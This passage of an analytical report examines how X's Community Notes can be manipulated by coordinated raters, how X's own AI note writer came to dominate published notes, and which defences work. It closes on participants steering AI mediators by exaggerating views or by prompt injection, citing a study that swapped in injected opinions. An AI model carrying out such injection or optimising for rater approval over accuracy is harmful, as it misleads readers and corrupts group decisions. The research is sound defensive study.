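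The simulations also left out parts of X's system that might catch coordination. The researchers' code, published as osome-iu's *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*, switches off a module that compares which posts raters select and another that predicts changes of status. It gives every rating almost the same time stamp, so the simulated system could not have detected a sudden burst of votes. The simulated raters also give no reasons for their ratings. With these checks running, an attack might need more accounts or might fail, but none of the four studies measures the difference.

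Selvam and colleagues' percentages describe X's main model as of January 2025. X has since added the Gaussian scorer and a check against population-sampled ratings, which the researchers developed in response to their own findings. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many notes a group could promote today. The underlying pattern should last as long as X uses the same kind of score. A group needs few coordinated raters to promote a note near the threshold, but a large number to promote one that many honest raters have rejected.

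Blocking a note should also remain easier than promoting one, because the publication threshold is high and many published notes sit just above it. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes one organised campaign, which tried to remove notes. X's check against population-sampled ratings can stop a suspicious note from appearing, but it cannot restore a good note that hostile raters have pushed below the threshold.

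## Who has shaped the notes on live platforms?

In simulations, a handful of coordinated accounts can hide a published note. In the best-documented real attempt, a small group of X users worked to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party during the 2024 UK general election.

### Five accounts in a British election

Indicator traced the effort to five accounts, two of which were active almost exclusively during the campaign. The five accounts concentrated on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to his party and its candidates. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which contributors use to argue that a post is not misleading, sometimes with identical text.

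Shared targets, copied text and accounts used almost only for one election together suggest that the accounts were coordinated. Rejecting most corrections of Sunak's posts would not be enough on its own, since any loyal Conservative might do that. One person with five accounts, a few like-minded friends or a paid team could be responsible, and Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not answer its requests for comment.

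Notes on the 84 posts lost their published status more often than usual. That fits Laprevotte's simulation, in which five accounts could block two-thirds of published notes, but it does not prove that these five accounts caused the losses. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, the odds that a published note later disappears are 18% higher on political posts and 22% higher when the post's author has a verified account. Notes on a prime minister's posts during an election would probably have disappeared unusually often without any campaign. The best test would compare them with notes on equally prominent politicians whom the group left alone. Some of the group's arguments were also correct, as Indicator acknowledged, so not every note that came down was a sound correction.

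Indicator called this possibly the first documented case of systematic manipulation of Community Notes for political purposes. A single case is little evidence of how common such campaigns are. Groups that leave less obvious traces than copied text would be harder to find, so the known cases may be the less careful ones.

### What happens to ratings after a note appears

Backlash against published notes is much easier to document than conspiracy. *Consensus Stability* found that 30.2% of published notes later disappeared. The study counted ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after each note first appeared, and used past ratings to sort raters into those who usually agreed with the note's writer, those who usually disagreed, and everyone else.

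When notes were published, the number of ratings per interval immediately rose by 39.3%. The rise was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that stayed up. The table shows the immediate change in "helpful" ratings minus "not helpful" ratings per interval.

| Raters | Share of ratings | Notes that stayed up | Notes that later disappeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually agree with the writer | 26.5% | +0.087 | +0.298 |
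| Everyone else | 65.6% | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Usually disagree with the writer | 7.9% | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Notes that stayed up and notes that later disappeared both gained more approval than disapproval, and those that disappeared gained the most. A note can still disappear because a few low ratings from the other side outweigh extra support from the writer's own side.

The researchers then reran X's algorithm without the ratings that the writers' allies and opponents had submitted after publication. The scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially, and most when the researchers removed only the opponents' ratings. They concluded that notes disappear more because of ideologically polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality. Opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources as well as against weaker ones, which supports this conclusion.

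The rerun supports a narrower conclusion, because removing the ratings of people chosen because they often disagree would raise the score of almost any note. Some of those people may have had good reasons to disagree, and a bridging system is meant to give weight to these raters. Chance also explains some of the losses. Notes can cross the threshold because their early ratings happen to be high, so some will fall back as more people rate them, even if nobody is hostile.

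The researchers accept that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. In the eight hours around publication, the writers' usual opponents submitted 110,103 ratings, or about 2.5 per published note. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, that many "not helpful" ratings would be enough to take down a typical note, so a few sincere opponents can have the same effect as the five British accounts. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to look at how the same accounts behave across many notes, as Indicator did.

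Notes disappeared more often from posts about health and less often from posts about science and economics. They also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning authors. That difference could come from the mix of raters, the quality of the notes or organised effort.

### Who does the rating, and on what

Contributors mostly choose which posts to work on, and politics influences their choices. Earlier research reviewed in *Consensus Stability* found that contributors tend to write notes on posts by people from the other party and to rate the other party's notes as unhelpful. Overall, they flag posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. By contrast, users of X's "Request Community Note" button disproportionately target Democrats. Neither imbalance proves bias, because nobody knows whether the two parties' supporters post misleading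 claims at the same rate.

Requests have become more important since AI note writers arrived. Miller and colleagues explain that X uses these requests, along with other signs of doubt such as users asking its chatbot Grok whether a post is true, to build the lists of posts that AI writers work from. People who never write or rate a note can therefore influence which posts get one. X limits this by giving more weight to requesters whose earlier requests led to published notes.

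A small share of raters also does most of the rating. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the positions that the algorithm infers, gives the most detailed figures. The most active 1% of raters submitted 23.1% of all ratings, and the most active 10% submitted 61.5%. Each of them can rate a note only once, but they rate many notes and largely determine what the axis of disagreement measures. Their views may not represent those of other contributors. When a note attracts mostly occasional raters, the software has little evidence about where they stand, so chance plays a larger part in whether it publishes the note.

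*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that raters' political leanings become more polarised as their activity increases. The model may cause part of this pattern, because its penalties keep the estimated leanings of raters with short histories close to zero. Rerunning the algorithm without small groups of the most active raters significantly changed the set of published notes. Some notes that had failed now appeared, and some that had succeeded did not. The size of these groups is uncertain, because the smallest percentage in the paper is probably a misprint. It would amount to less than one person in a system with over a million raters.

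This dependence is not evidence of abuse, because many notes sit close to the threshold and removing any group that supplies a large share of the ratings would change the outcome for some of them. X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which can stop those raters from getting a note published but doesn't help a note they have voted down.

### From a few bots to most published notes

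Raters can choose only among the notes that have been written, and within a year AI writers came to supply most of those that succeed. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (November 2025) gives an early count, and DiResta's *Briefing* (2026), written with two Indicator journalists, gives the most recent. The table includes both, along with three counts made in between.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of published notes | Source |
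| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% | CJR |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's own AI writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | The six accounts of X's own AI writer | 55% | DiResta |

The last two rows leave out every AI writer that X does not run, so the total share of AI notes was higher. The official counts also miss some automation. CJR described an account, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, that had written over 50,000 notes in a year warning users about deceptive websites without using X's official interface for AI writers. Studies that identify AI writers by that interface, as R Street's did, would classify such an account as human.

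For most of this time, outsiders did not know who ran the leading accounts. In May 2026, Indicator described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In June, R Street warned that a small number of unknown operators could give the published notes a consistent slant. X's engineers then published a paper on the Community Writer, the company's own AI note writer, along with its code. Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team described it in a thread on X. The code lists the accounts that the Community Writer uses.

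DiResta and her co-authors used this information to match the accounts to the public data. In September 2026, the six Community Writer accounts submitted more than 90% of all AI notes and wrote 55% of all published notes. Twitter had created the programme partly so that users, rather than the company, would decide which posts needed correcting. DiResta argues that X has taken much of that power back.

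### How X's writer works

The Community Writer starts with lists of posts that users have questioned. One model estimates how likely each post is to receive a published note and drops the least likely. Two language models, Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data, then research the remaining posts and draft notes. Several more models reject drafts that repeat recent mistakes, that cite sources that do not match the images in the post, or that they predict raters will not find helpful. After a note is submitted, another model tracks its ratings and deletes it if it seems likely to fail.

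In June 2026 this process produced drafts for about 240,000 posts. X submitted notes on about 40,000 of them, and raters approved about 3,600. X's models therefore filter out most drafts before any human rates them.

Miller and colleagues, who all work for X's Community Notes team, respond to the concern about ownership by saying that the Community Writer follows the same rules as other AI writers. It runs outside the company's internal systems and gets its posts through the interface open to every AI writer. It had to pass the same entry test, and the same public algorithm scores its notes. Its daily quota also depends on its record, which is the number of its notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, as a share of those it submitted. A writer scoring 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one scoring 20% may submit 500.

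Identical rules can still favour a competitor with more resources. DiResta points out that X runs its own models on its own systems and can afford tens of thousands of drafts, while an outside volunteer would have to pay for them. Posts on X are among the sources that notes cite most, because the correction to a misleading post is often in another post. X's engineers can search those posts for free. DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumours, but government websites often blocked it. When election officials posted an explanation of an incident on X, the bot could not read it unless she paid for access.

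X may also have an advantage in training data. Miller and colleagues mention in a footnote that X prohibits developers from using its interfaces or content to train or fine-tune foundation or frontier models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. X itself used Community Notes data to adapt Grok to the task. X releases those data publicly, so it is unclear how much the ban hinders competitors.

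Speed adds to the advantage of X's Community Writer. When it and another AI writer both propose notes for a post, its note comes first 95% of the time, excluding deleted notes. Early notes have more time to gather the ratings they need. Successful notes raise a writer's quota and unlock larger lists of posts and live data on how raters from each side are responding. Any AI writer can earn these benefits, but one that is already ahead will earn them sooner.

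### Whether AI notes are better

In R Street's seven months of data, AI writers did better than human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters judged 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones. AI writers also did better on divisive subjects, with 15.8% of their political notes published, compared with 5.7% of human ones. They needed fewer ratings per published note, 304 against 908 for human writers, which R Street calculated by dividing all ratings by the number of published notes.

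These comparisons favor AI writers because X gives them lists of posts that users have already questioned, whereas people can write about anything. Deletion also makes the verdicts harder to interpret, since a note that its writer withdraws early never becomes "not helpful". When DiResta and her co-authors included deleted notes, about 9% of the Community Writer's notes were published, which is similar to other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues found a higher rate for the Community Writer than for other AI writers among notes with enough ratings to judge, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

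Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, came closer to a fair comparison. They built an AI writer that used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write, and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Raters approved 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes. But on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and human notes had received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

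To allow for this difference in exposure, Li and Bakker analysed individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Among raters at the centre of the political axis, human notes averaged 0.785 and AI notes scored 0.104 higher. When the researchers split raters into three groups, the AI's advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes therefore did at least as well as human notes in every group, which is useful for a bridging system, but their appeal was not equal across the spectrum.

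The advantage also shrinks when the same people judge both notes. Raters who had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. When they preferred one, they chose the AI note 54.4% of the time. Li and Bakker then recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and AI notes averaged 0.21 while human notes averaged 0.18. Slightly more AI notes passed the test for publication, but the difference was not statistically significant.

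Raters often dismissed AI notes as unnecessary. In Li and Bakker's matched comparison, they gave that reason in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. R Street found the same weakness, for example in a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. AI writers can submit a note only if they classify the post as misleading, so they cannot write notes defending a post as accurate. However, raters were more likely to praise AI notes than human notes for their sources and neutral wording. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters and the BBC far more often than human writers did, while human writers cited posts on X more than four times as often as the AI writer.

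All of these results measure rater approval, which is also what the systems optimize for. Miller and colleagues trained their models to predict which notes raters would find helpful, and they judge the Community Writer mainly by how raters respond. That makes ratings a weaker test of quality than they were when people wrote every note. An AI writer trained on past ratings may learn to be accurate and clear, but it may also learn which phrasings raters accept. Only an outside check of the notes' accuracy could distinguish the two. Miller and colleagues cite one such check from 2024, in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But that sample dates from before X admitted AI writers, and it covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

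### What raters can and cannot stop

Human raters catch some errors in AI-written notes. CJR found AI notes in late 2025 that treated Donald Trump as a private citizen or assumed his presidency ended in 2021, and raters kept them from being shown. In another case, raters only partly succeeded. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note falsely claiming that a current news clip of large protest crowds in Boston was from 2017. X never published the note, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

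A company could bias the notes by not writing some of the true ones, without having to get a false one past the raters. Human contributors can still write about any post, and 30% of the posts with a published note in June 2026 had no AI proposal. But a writer that supplies half the published notes has a large influence over which subjects get corrected, whether or not anyone intends it.

Training for approval already narrows the choice of subjects. The Community Writer's selection model favours posts on which raters are predicted to agree. The broadest list of posts included 73.4% of those that had received a published note from a human writer, but only 55.8% remained after the selection model was applied. X therefore passed over about a quarter of the listed posts that had such a note. Posts that divide raters or that few people see are the most likely to drop out.

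X has reason for this caution because raters are volunteers with limited time. According to DiResta, the share of notes waiting for more ratings has stayed near 88% for three years. The Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those published, but its notes received only 22% of ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to a note that was eventually published, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. By these figures, the Community Writer makes better use of raters' time than human writers do. It does so partly by avoiding posts on which agreement is difficult, and those may be the posts on which readers most need a correction.

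R Street suggests going further and sending raters first to notes from writers whose notes usually succeed. It estimates that 6,193 more AI notes would have been published if raters had judged the ones they never got to. This assumes the unjudged notes were as good as the judged ones, although raters may have skipped them because they seemed unnecessary. Because X is the largest writer, this rule would also direct volunteers' attention to the company's own notes.

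Miller and colleagues say that AI writers add to human writers' work rather than replace it, citing an 86% rise in daily published notes in the year to September 2026. R Street also found that people proposed a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026. But if X's accounts wrote 55% of published notes in September 2026, everyone else wrote 45% of a total that had grown by 86%. That is about 84% of the number published a year earlier, before X admitted any AI writers. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different weeks, and the drop may have other causes, since human writers' success rate was already falling before 2025. Still, the growth in published notes seems to come entirely from AI, and some AI notes have probably replaced human ones.

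The same uncertainty affects another of X's figures. For 42% of the posts with a published note in June 2026, only AI writers had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write their own. That is probably true of some people, but others may never have seen the post, or may have given up competing with a faster writer.

Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and a co-author of the paper, told Indicator in May that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", and pointed to their growing number on the site. The notes do need human approval, which the Community Writer fails to get more than 90% of the time. But the growth reflects both how many notes X submits and how much people value them, so growth alone cannot show that raters would have chosen these notes over others.

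Nobody has shown that X favours its own notes in the scoring or avoids particular subjects for political reasons, but it now has the means and a possible motive. DiResta points out that X's owner, Elon Musk, frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories, and notes on posts like his are among those the company would have most reason to prevent. Raters would struggle to detect such bias because each of them sees one note at a time. X marks AI-written notes with purple text on the rating form, but until the autumn of 2026 raters had no public way of knowing that the AI usually belonged to X.

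## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most of X's safeguards add a condition that a note must meet before the public sees it. Each condition makes it harder to promote a bad note but gives hostile raters another way to block a good one. X is therefore better protected against promotion than against suppression, although suppression was easier in the simulations and was the aim of the British campaign.

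### X's existing safeguards

X searches for accounts whose ratings match unusually often. According to Selvam and colleagues, it may drop those accounts' ratings, or recalculate scores without them to find notes that depended on those ratings. In 2025 X extended the search to coordination between note writers and raters. Social Media Today quoted X's announcement that ratings with anomalous correlations would no longer help a note achieve helpful status. The outlet took this to cover coordinated rejection as well, but X mentioned only support.

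This check comes closest to detecting fabricated agreement, because accounts that support the same notes leave a shared record. That record builds up only as a group reuses its accounts, so a group that targets a single note leaves little evidence. Sincere raters can also have similar records. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* found that raters repeatedly rate notes on posts by the same authors, and that the most active raters do so most. Two strangers who follow the same senator may therefore rate many of the same notes the same way. A strict detector would discard some of their ratings, while a lenient one would miss careful groups.

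The recalculation without the most active 0.1% of raters would exclude roughly 1,300 of the 1.3 million raters that the same study counted up to December 2025. The average rater had submitted about 140 ratings. The accounts that Selvam and colleagues simulated had only 100 practice ratings each, so this check would not affect them until they had rated a great many more notes.

X requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the axis. A group fabricating agreement already meets this requirement, because its accounts' rating histories are designed to place them on both sides. Selvam and colleagues estimate that the requirement adds at most a few ratings to the number a group needs. It is more useful against ordinary partisan crowds, whose members are all on one side.

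Finally, X can delay a note for up to 180 minutes beyond the usual preview period. Under the rules X documented in March 2025, it does this when a statistical model predicts that the note will later lose its published status. The prediction is based on how many ratings came from each side, whether they arrived in a burst, and how people rated other notes on the same post. If the note still qualifies when the time is up, X publishes it. The delay gives honest raters time to respond, but it cannot stop a group that keeps the note qualified until the delay ends.

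X calibrated the model to delay at most 60% of the notes that go on to keep their published status, so it can hold up many sound notes in a system that is already slow.

### Asking contributors chosen at random

None of these safeguards prevents a group from choosing its target. X weakens that advantage by checking a note's overall score against population-sampled ratings, which come from people X asks to rate the note. It deployed this check as part of the work by Selvam and colleagues. If a note scores 0.45 overall but 0.10 among the people X asked, X does not publish it, because the gap suggests that the support came from people who sought the note out.

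Random selection raises an attacker's costs because most of the attacker's accounts won't be chosen to rate a given note. If only a random 1% of contributors could rate each note, a group that needed ten ratings would have to control about 1,000 accounts to expect ten of them to be chosen. A month of phone service for those accounts would cost about $3,000, instead of $30 for ten accounts. X's less strict version still lets everyone rate, which keeps up the number of ratings, so the hundredfold increase is only a rough indication of the protection on X.

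The protection also grows with the number of contributors. If X invited 100 people at random from 1.3 million contributors, a group would need about 130,000 accounts to expect ten invitations. TikTok reported about 80,000 contributors in July 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, so a group there would need only about 8,000 accounts under the same design.

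The check has two practical weaknesses. Laprevotte found that many notes have few population-sampled ratings. Scores also shrink when ratings are few. If a note's unexplained support averages 0.6 per rating, it scores 0.52 with 60 ratings but 0.38 with 15, even without manipulation. Unless X corrects for this, it must tolerate a sizeable gap between the two scores, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping the gap within that tolerance.

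Requested ratings could in principle also help against suppression. X could publish a note that the people it asked found helpful, even if other raters had pushed the note's overall score below the threshold. But that would let a small sample overrule many sincere objections, so X would need many more requested ratings per note, and contributors' time is already scarce.

### Giving careful raters more weight

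X either counts a rater or excludes them, and Goyal and colleagues propose a more gradual approach. Their method, quality-sensitive matrix factorization, adds one number to the model for each rater, which this section calls the rater's weight:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + (rater's weight × note's helpfulness score) + (rater's position × note's position)

In X's model, every weight is effectively 1. Here the software estimates the weight from the rater's history. It takes the part of each past rating that the mean, generosity and positions leave unexplained, and measures how closely these remainders rise and fall with the notes' scores. Someone who rates at random gets a low weight, and so does someone who rates purely by party. The weights then determine how much each person's remainder counts towards a new note's score:

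note's score = sum of (weight × remainder) / (sum of weight² + penalty)

Suppose a careful rater with a weight of 1.2 leaves a remainder of 0.6 on a note, and a careless rater with a weight of 0.5 leaves −0.4. Ignoring the penalty, the weighted average gives the note a score of 0.31, whereas a plain average would give 0.10.

The researchers considered a simpler method that gives more weight to people whose ratings the model predicts well, but it favoured the strongest partisans because their ratings are the easiest to predict. The researchers' own method did not have this bias. Its weights had almost no correlation with a rater's distance from the centre (−0.075) and averaged 0.98 on one side of the axis and 1.01 on the other.

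Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. Most weights stayed close to 1. The 1% of raters with the lowest weights had at most 0.48 times the ordinary influence, and the 1% with the highest had at least 1.45 times. To check whether the weight reflects a lasting trait, they split each person's ratings in half at random and compared a simple estimate of the trait from each half. The correlation was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, so the estimate is much less reliable for occasional raters.

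The new method also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy that the standard model reached with 20 to 160 ratings. However, the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each model's early scores with its own later ones, and a model's scores can settle quickly on wrong values. They therefore also ran both models on artificial data with known note quality. The new method's error was 26% lower than the standard model's when 30% of the raters were bad, and about 6% lower when none were.

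In the researchers' simulated attacks by partisan groups on real notes, the new method reduced the square of how far the notes' scores moved by between 8% and 39%. The scores themselves moved between 4% and 22% less, a smaller improvement than the squared figures suggest. The method therefore reduces the damage from coordinated suppression but does not come close to preventing it.

### The patient attacker

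Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could rate honestly for a long time to earn a high weight, then use it against a few chosen notes. This would add little influence, because even the top 1% of weights start at only 1.45. The attacker would benefit more from the long honest record, which would hide the later dishonest ratings.

An account with a long honest record can submit a few hostile ratings and lose little weight. In a simplified case, suppose an account has rated 100 notes perfectly honestly and has a weight of 1. It then submits one hostile rating that is as wrong as the others were right. Ignoring the penalty, and assuming all the notes are equally far from a score of zero, its weight falls only to 99/101, or 0.98. After ten such ratings, its weight is 0.82.

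The same pattern appeared in the coordinated test, where the attackers were real raters with at least 50 past ratings. The method reduced squared displacement by 8% for groups of ten whose members each attacked ten notes, and by 39% for groups of 40 whose members each attacked 40 notes. It therefore protects least against small, selective groups, which are also the hardest to detect from correlated ratings.

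Worse, a large group could change the scores that the software uses to judge everyone. X's filter for unreliable raters failed this way in the Indiana simulations. Goyal and colleagues accept that their method has the same weakness, because it also takes its standard from the crowd.

They suggest two adjustments. Giving recent ratings more weight would expose a sudden change in behaviour sooner and let careless raters recover their influence. Starting newcomers at a weight of 0 instead of 1 would make them earn their influence, but notes would take longer to gather enough evidence. Neither would fully stop a patient attacker, who could keep mixing honest ratings with dishonest ones.

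### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's precedent rule adds a second way for a note to be published. It compares the ratings on a new note with those on notes that X published in the past, without using the new note's helpfulness score. For each side of the axis, the rule records the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of raters at least 0.35 from the centre. It measures support and opposition relative to each rater's usual generosity and caps the influence of any single account.

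A new note must then pass four tests:

1. Its evidence is at least as strong as that of five published notes on all eight measures.
2. No note that X judged "not helpful" has evidence at least as strong on all eight.
3. Its total support is worth about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass the other tests if one more rater on either side opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and another 35,945 that X had not, which would have increased the total by 39%. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Population-sampled raters marked 85.8% of the additions helpful, about the same as for notes that only X published (86.5%) but below X's average of 90.8%.

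Deciding early also makes this rule less reliable. Of the notes the rule added before X would have locked their status, 34.1% no longer qualified once later ratings arrived. If X waited until the lock to decide, the rule would add only 22,351 notes, but 91.0% of their sampled ratings would be "helpful".

Laprevotte proves that the fourth test prevents one extra opposing rating from undoing a note's match with five precedents. The proof assumes that raters' positions and generosity stay fixed, the list of precedents does not change, and nobody withdraws a rating. It doesn't cover two hostile accounts, or one that changes its own position by rating other notes.

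The guarantee also reduces the number of notes the rule adds. Without the fourth test, the rule would add 139,019 notes, though of lower quality (82.7% "helpful"). If the test required notes to withstand two hostile ratings, the rule would add only 8,588 and would be slower than X.

Laprevotte proposes running the rule alongside X's and publishing a note if either rule would. Hostile raters would then have to make a good note fail both rules to suppress it, but a group promoting a bad note would need to satisfy only one. The table shows what happened when he added ratings from accounts with established histories. The main model represents X's rule, and the last two versions of the other rule publish a note only if it would still qualify without its one or two strongest supporting ratings.

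| System | Notes added | Median speed against X | One account blocks | Five accounts block | Five accounts promote | Ten accounts promote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main model alone | – | – | 24.4% | 66.4% | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| With the precedent rule | 35,945 | 0.9 hours faster | 5.6% | 52.5% | 17.7% | 48.0% |
| Without the strongest supporter | 19,927 | 0.2 hours faster | 8.3% | 55.9% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
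| Without the two strongest supporters | 10,141 | 0.4 hours slower | 13.3% | 58.8% | 7.0% | 27.2% |

The precedent rule greatly reduces how many notes one account can block but helps much less against five. Ten accounts could still block 78.7% of published notes, compared with 82.9% under the main model alone. The rule also let a group of five promote more than four times as many waiting notes. The simulation probably overstates this increase, because it gave established accounts the maximum possible influence under the new rule but not under the main model. It also left out X's other checks, including the one based on population-sampled ratings, which might stop some of the promoted notes. Combining that check with the precedent rule looks promising, since each compensates for the other's weakness, but Laprevotte did not test this.

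### Identity checks, thresholds and more axes

Platforms could also make accounts harder to obtain, for example by requiring older accounts or stricter phone checks. Selvam and colleagues observe that this would exclude some legitimate contributors. It also wouldn't stop a group of real people with one account each, which may be what Indicator found in Britain. Puzzles that block automated rating also slow honest raters.

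Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.45 would make it harder to promote a note. The note with ten ratings and a score of 0.35 would need ten extra "helpful" ratings instead of four. An honest note whose unexplained support averages 0.5 per rating would also need more ratings, 81 instead of 36. Published notes tend to score just above 0.40, so most of them would no longer qualify under the main model.

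With a second axis of disagreement, fabricated accounts would need to look diverse in two respects instead of one. Goyal and colleagues ran both of their models with two axes and found that the extra axis helped notes that already had many ratings but hurt those still waiting for more. With only ten ratings per note, the standard model's error against its own later scores was 17% larger with two axes than with one. With 160 ratings, it was about 10% smaller.

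Keeping the ratings and code secret would make attacks harder to plan, but publishing them directly saves attackers little money. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of preparing the text of all the notes for a model that predicts their scores at $20 or less.

| Defence | Promotion | Suppression | Speed | Openness | Ease of joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting correlated raters | Catches groups that reuse accounts | Unclear whether it covers hostile ratings | Little effect | Code stays public | May discount sincere raters who behave alike |
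| Recalculating without the top 0.1% | Limits heavily reused accounts | No help | Some notes need more ratings | No change | No change |
| Minimum support from both sides | Fabricated agreement already meets it | No help | Notes wait for the second side | No change | No change |
| Waiting period | Gives honest raters time to object | Gives hostile raters time too | Adds 30 minutes or more | No change | No change |
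| Population-sampled check | Strong, especially on large platforms | Cannot restore a blocked note | Uses scarce rating time | Sampled ratings stay public | No change |
| Quality-sensitive weights | Coordinated promotion untested | Scores move 4–22% less | 26–40% fewer ratings | Needs no outside labels | Newcomers start with normal weight |
| Precedent rule | Weaker: five accounts promote 17.7%, up from 4.0% | Stronger: one account blocks 5.6%, down from 24.4% | Median 0.9 hours faster | Can name each note's precedents | Newcomers count only after recalibration |
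| Stricter identity checks | Accounts cost more | Accounts cost more | Fewer raters may mean slower notes | No change | Harder |
| Higher threshold | Needs more ratings | Easier to keep notes below it | Slower | No change | No change |
| More axes | Probably harder | Untested | Slower for notes with few ratings | Scores harder to interpret | No change |
| Secret data and code | Harder to plan | Harder to plan | No change | Lost | No change |

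## Can participants or operators steer an AI mediator?

Raters on Community Notes can only choose among three buttons, but participants in AI mediation write free text. They can distort a result by overstating their views or by writing something that the language model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). Operators can also distort a result through their choice of model, prompt, question and pool of drafts. Researchers have tested prompt injection in some detail and operators' choices in part, but they have barely measured overstatement.

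### Overstating a view

The Habermas Machine gives each participant's opinion to both its drafting model and its prediction model, so an exaggerated opinion can change which drafts are written and which one wins the simulated election.

Rankings limit how much one participant can sway the election by exaggerating. Suppose the machine instead averaged predicted support out of 10. If the model predicts that three people would give draft M a 7 and draft S a 6, and that two would give M a 6 and S a 7, M wins with 33 total points to 32. If one of those two writes so angrily that the model predicts a 1 for M and a 10 for S, S wins by 35 to 28. With rankings, M wins by three people to two in both cases. Tessler and colleagues mention this drawback of rules that compare how strongly people feel.

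Exaggeration can still work if it changes the predicted order. Suppose five residents discuss how to spend a budget surplus, and three drafts each recommend a different option: a library, a park or more buses.

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | Library | Park | Buses |
| Resident 2 | Library | Buses | Park |
| Residents 3 and 4 | Park | Library | Buses |
| Resident 5 | Buses | Park | Library |

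The park beats each of the other options by 3 to 2 and wins. But if Maya writes that a park would be a complete waste of money, the model may predict that she ranks it last. Buses then beat the park by 3 to 2, the park beats the library by 3 to 2, and the library beats buses by 4 to 1. Under the Schulze rule, the library and the park now tie, so Maya's favourite, the library, could win.

The participants' own votes reduce this risk. If the park and the library both reach the final four, Maya must also vote dishonestly on the real ballot, because an honest vote would restore the park's majority. At the end, the group compares only the first winner and the revised statement. If a majority decides between them, nobody gains by voting against their real preference. Exaggeration matters most before anyone votes, because if it causes the simulated election to discard the park draft, the residents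 cannot vote for it.

Someone might also exploit critiques, which gave minorities more weight in the original experiments, by posing as an aggrieved minority to pull the revision their way. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. The researchers replaced participants' critiques with ones written by language models and had the mediator revise its statement again. Another model then compared the new statements with the originals. With the weakest stand-in, the new statements scored 13% below an unchanged statement when one critique was replaced and 30% below when all of them were. The researchers attribute the smaller effect of replacing one critique to the mediator, which they observed disregarding outlying critiques.

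That suggests a single extreme critique would often achieve little. But the stand-ins imitated people rather than exaggerating, and the participants' original opinions stayed in place, so the effect of overstated opinions remains unmeasured. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input, and that people who use it repeatedly may learn how to shift its results. They call for researchers to test this by deliberately attacking the system.

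Some of the proposed improvements could make it easier for participants to overstate their views. Letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings could help fix the model's mistakes, but it could also let a dishonest participant enter a false ranking directly. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would also reward anyone who claimed to find every draft except their favourite intolerable.

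### Instructions inside an opinion

Prompt injection is better understood because researchers can insert the text themselves and compare the results. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Toulouse, reports the most extensive test for consensus statements, revising a study that first appeared as *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus* (2025).

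The test used opinions that British participants wrote for the Habermas Machine in 2023. It covered 62 policy questions beginning with "Should", such as whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom. For each group, the researchers asked a language model to write a consensus statement from the real opinions. They then replaced one opinion with an injected text and asked for another statement. A separate classifier judged whether each statement supported the proposal, opposed it or was ambiguous.

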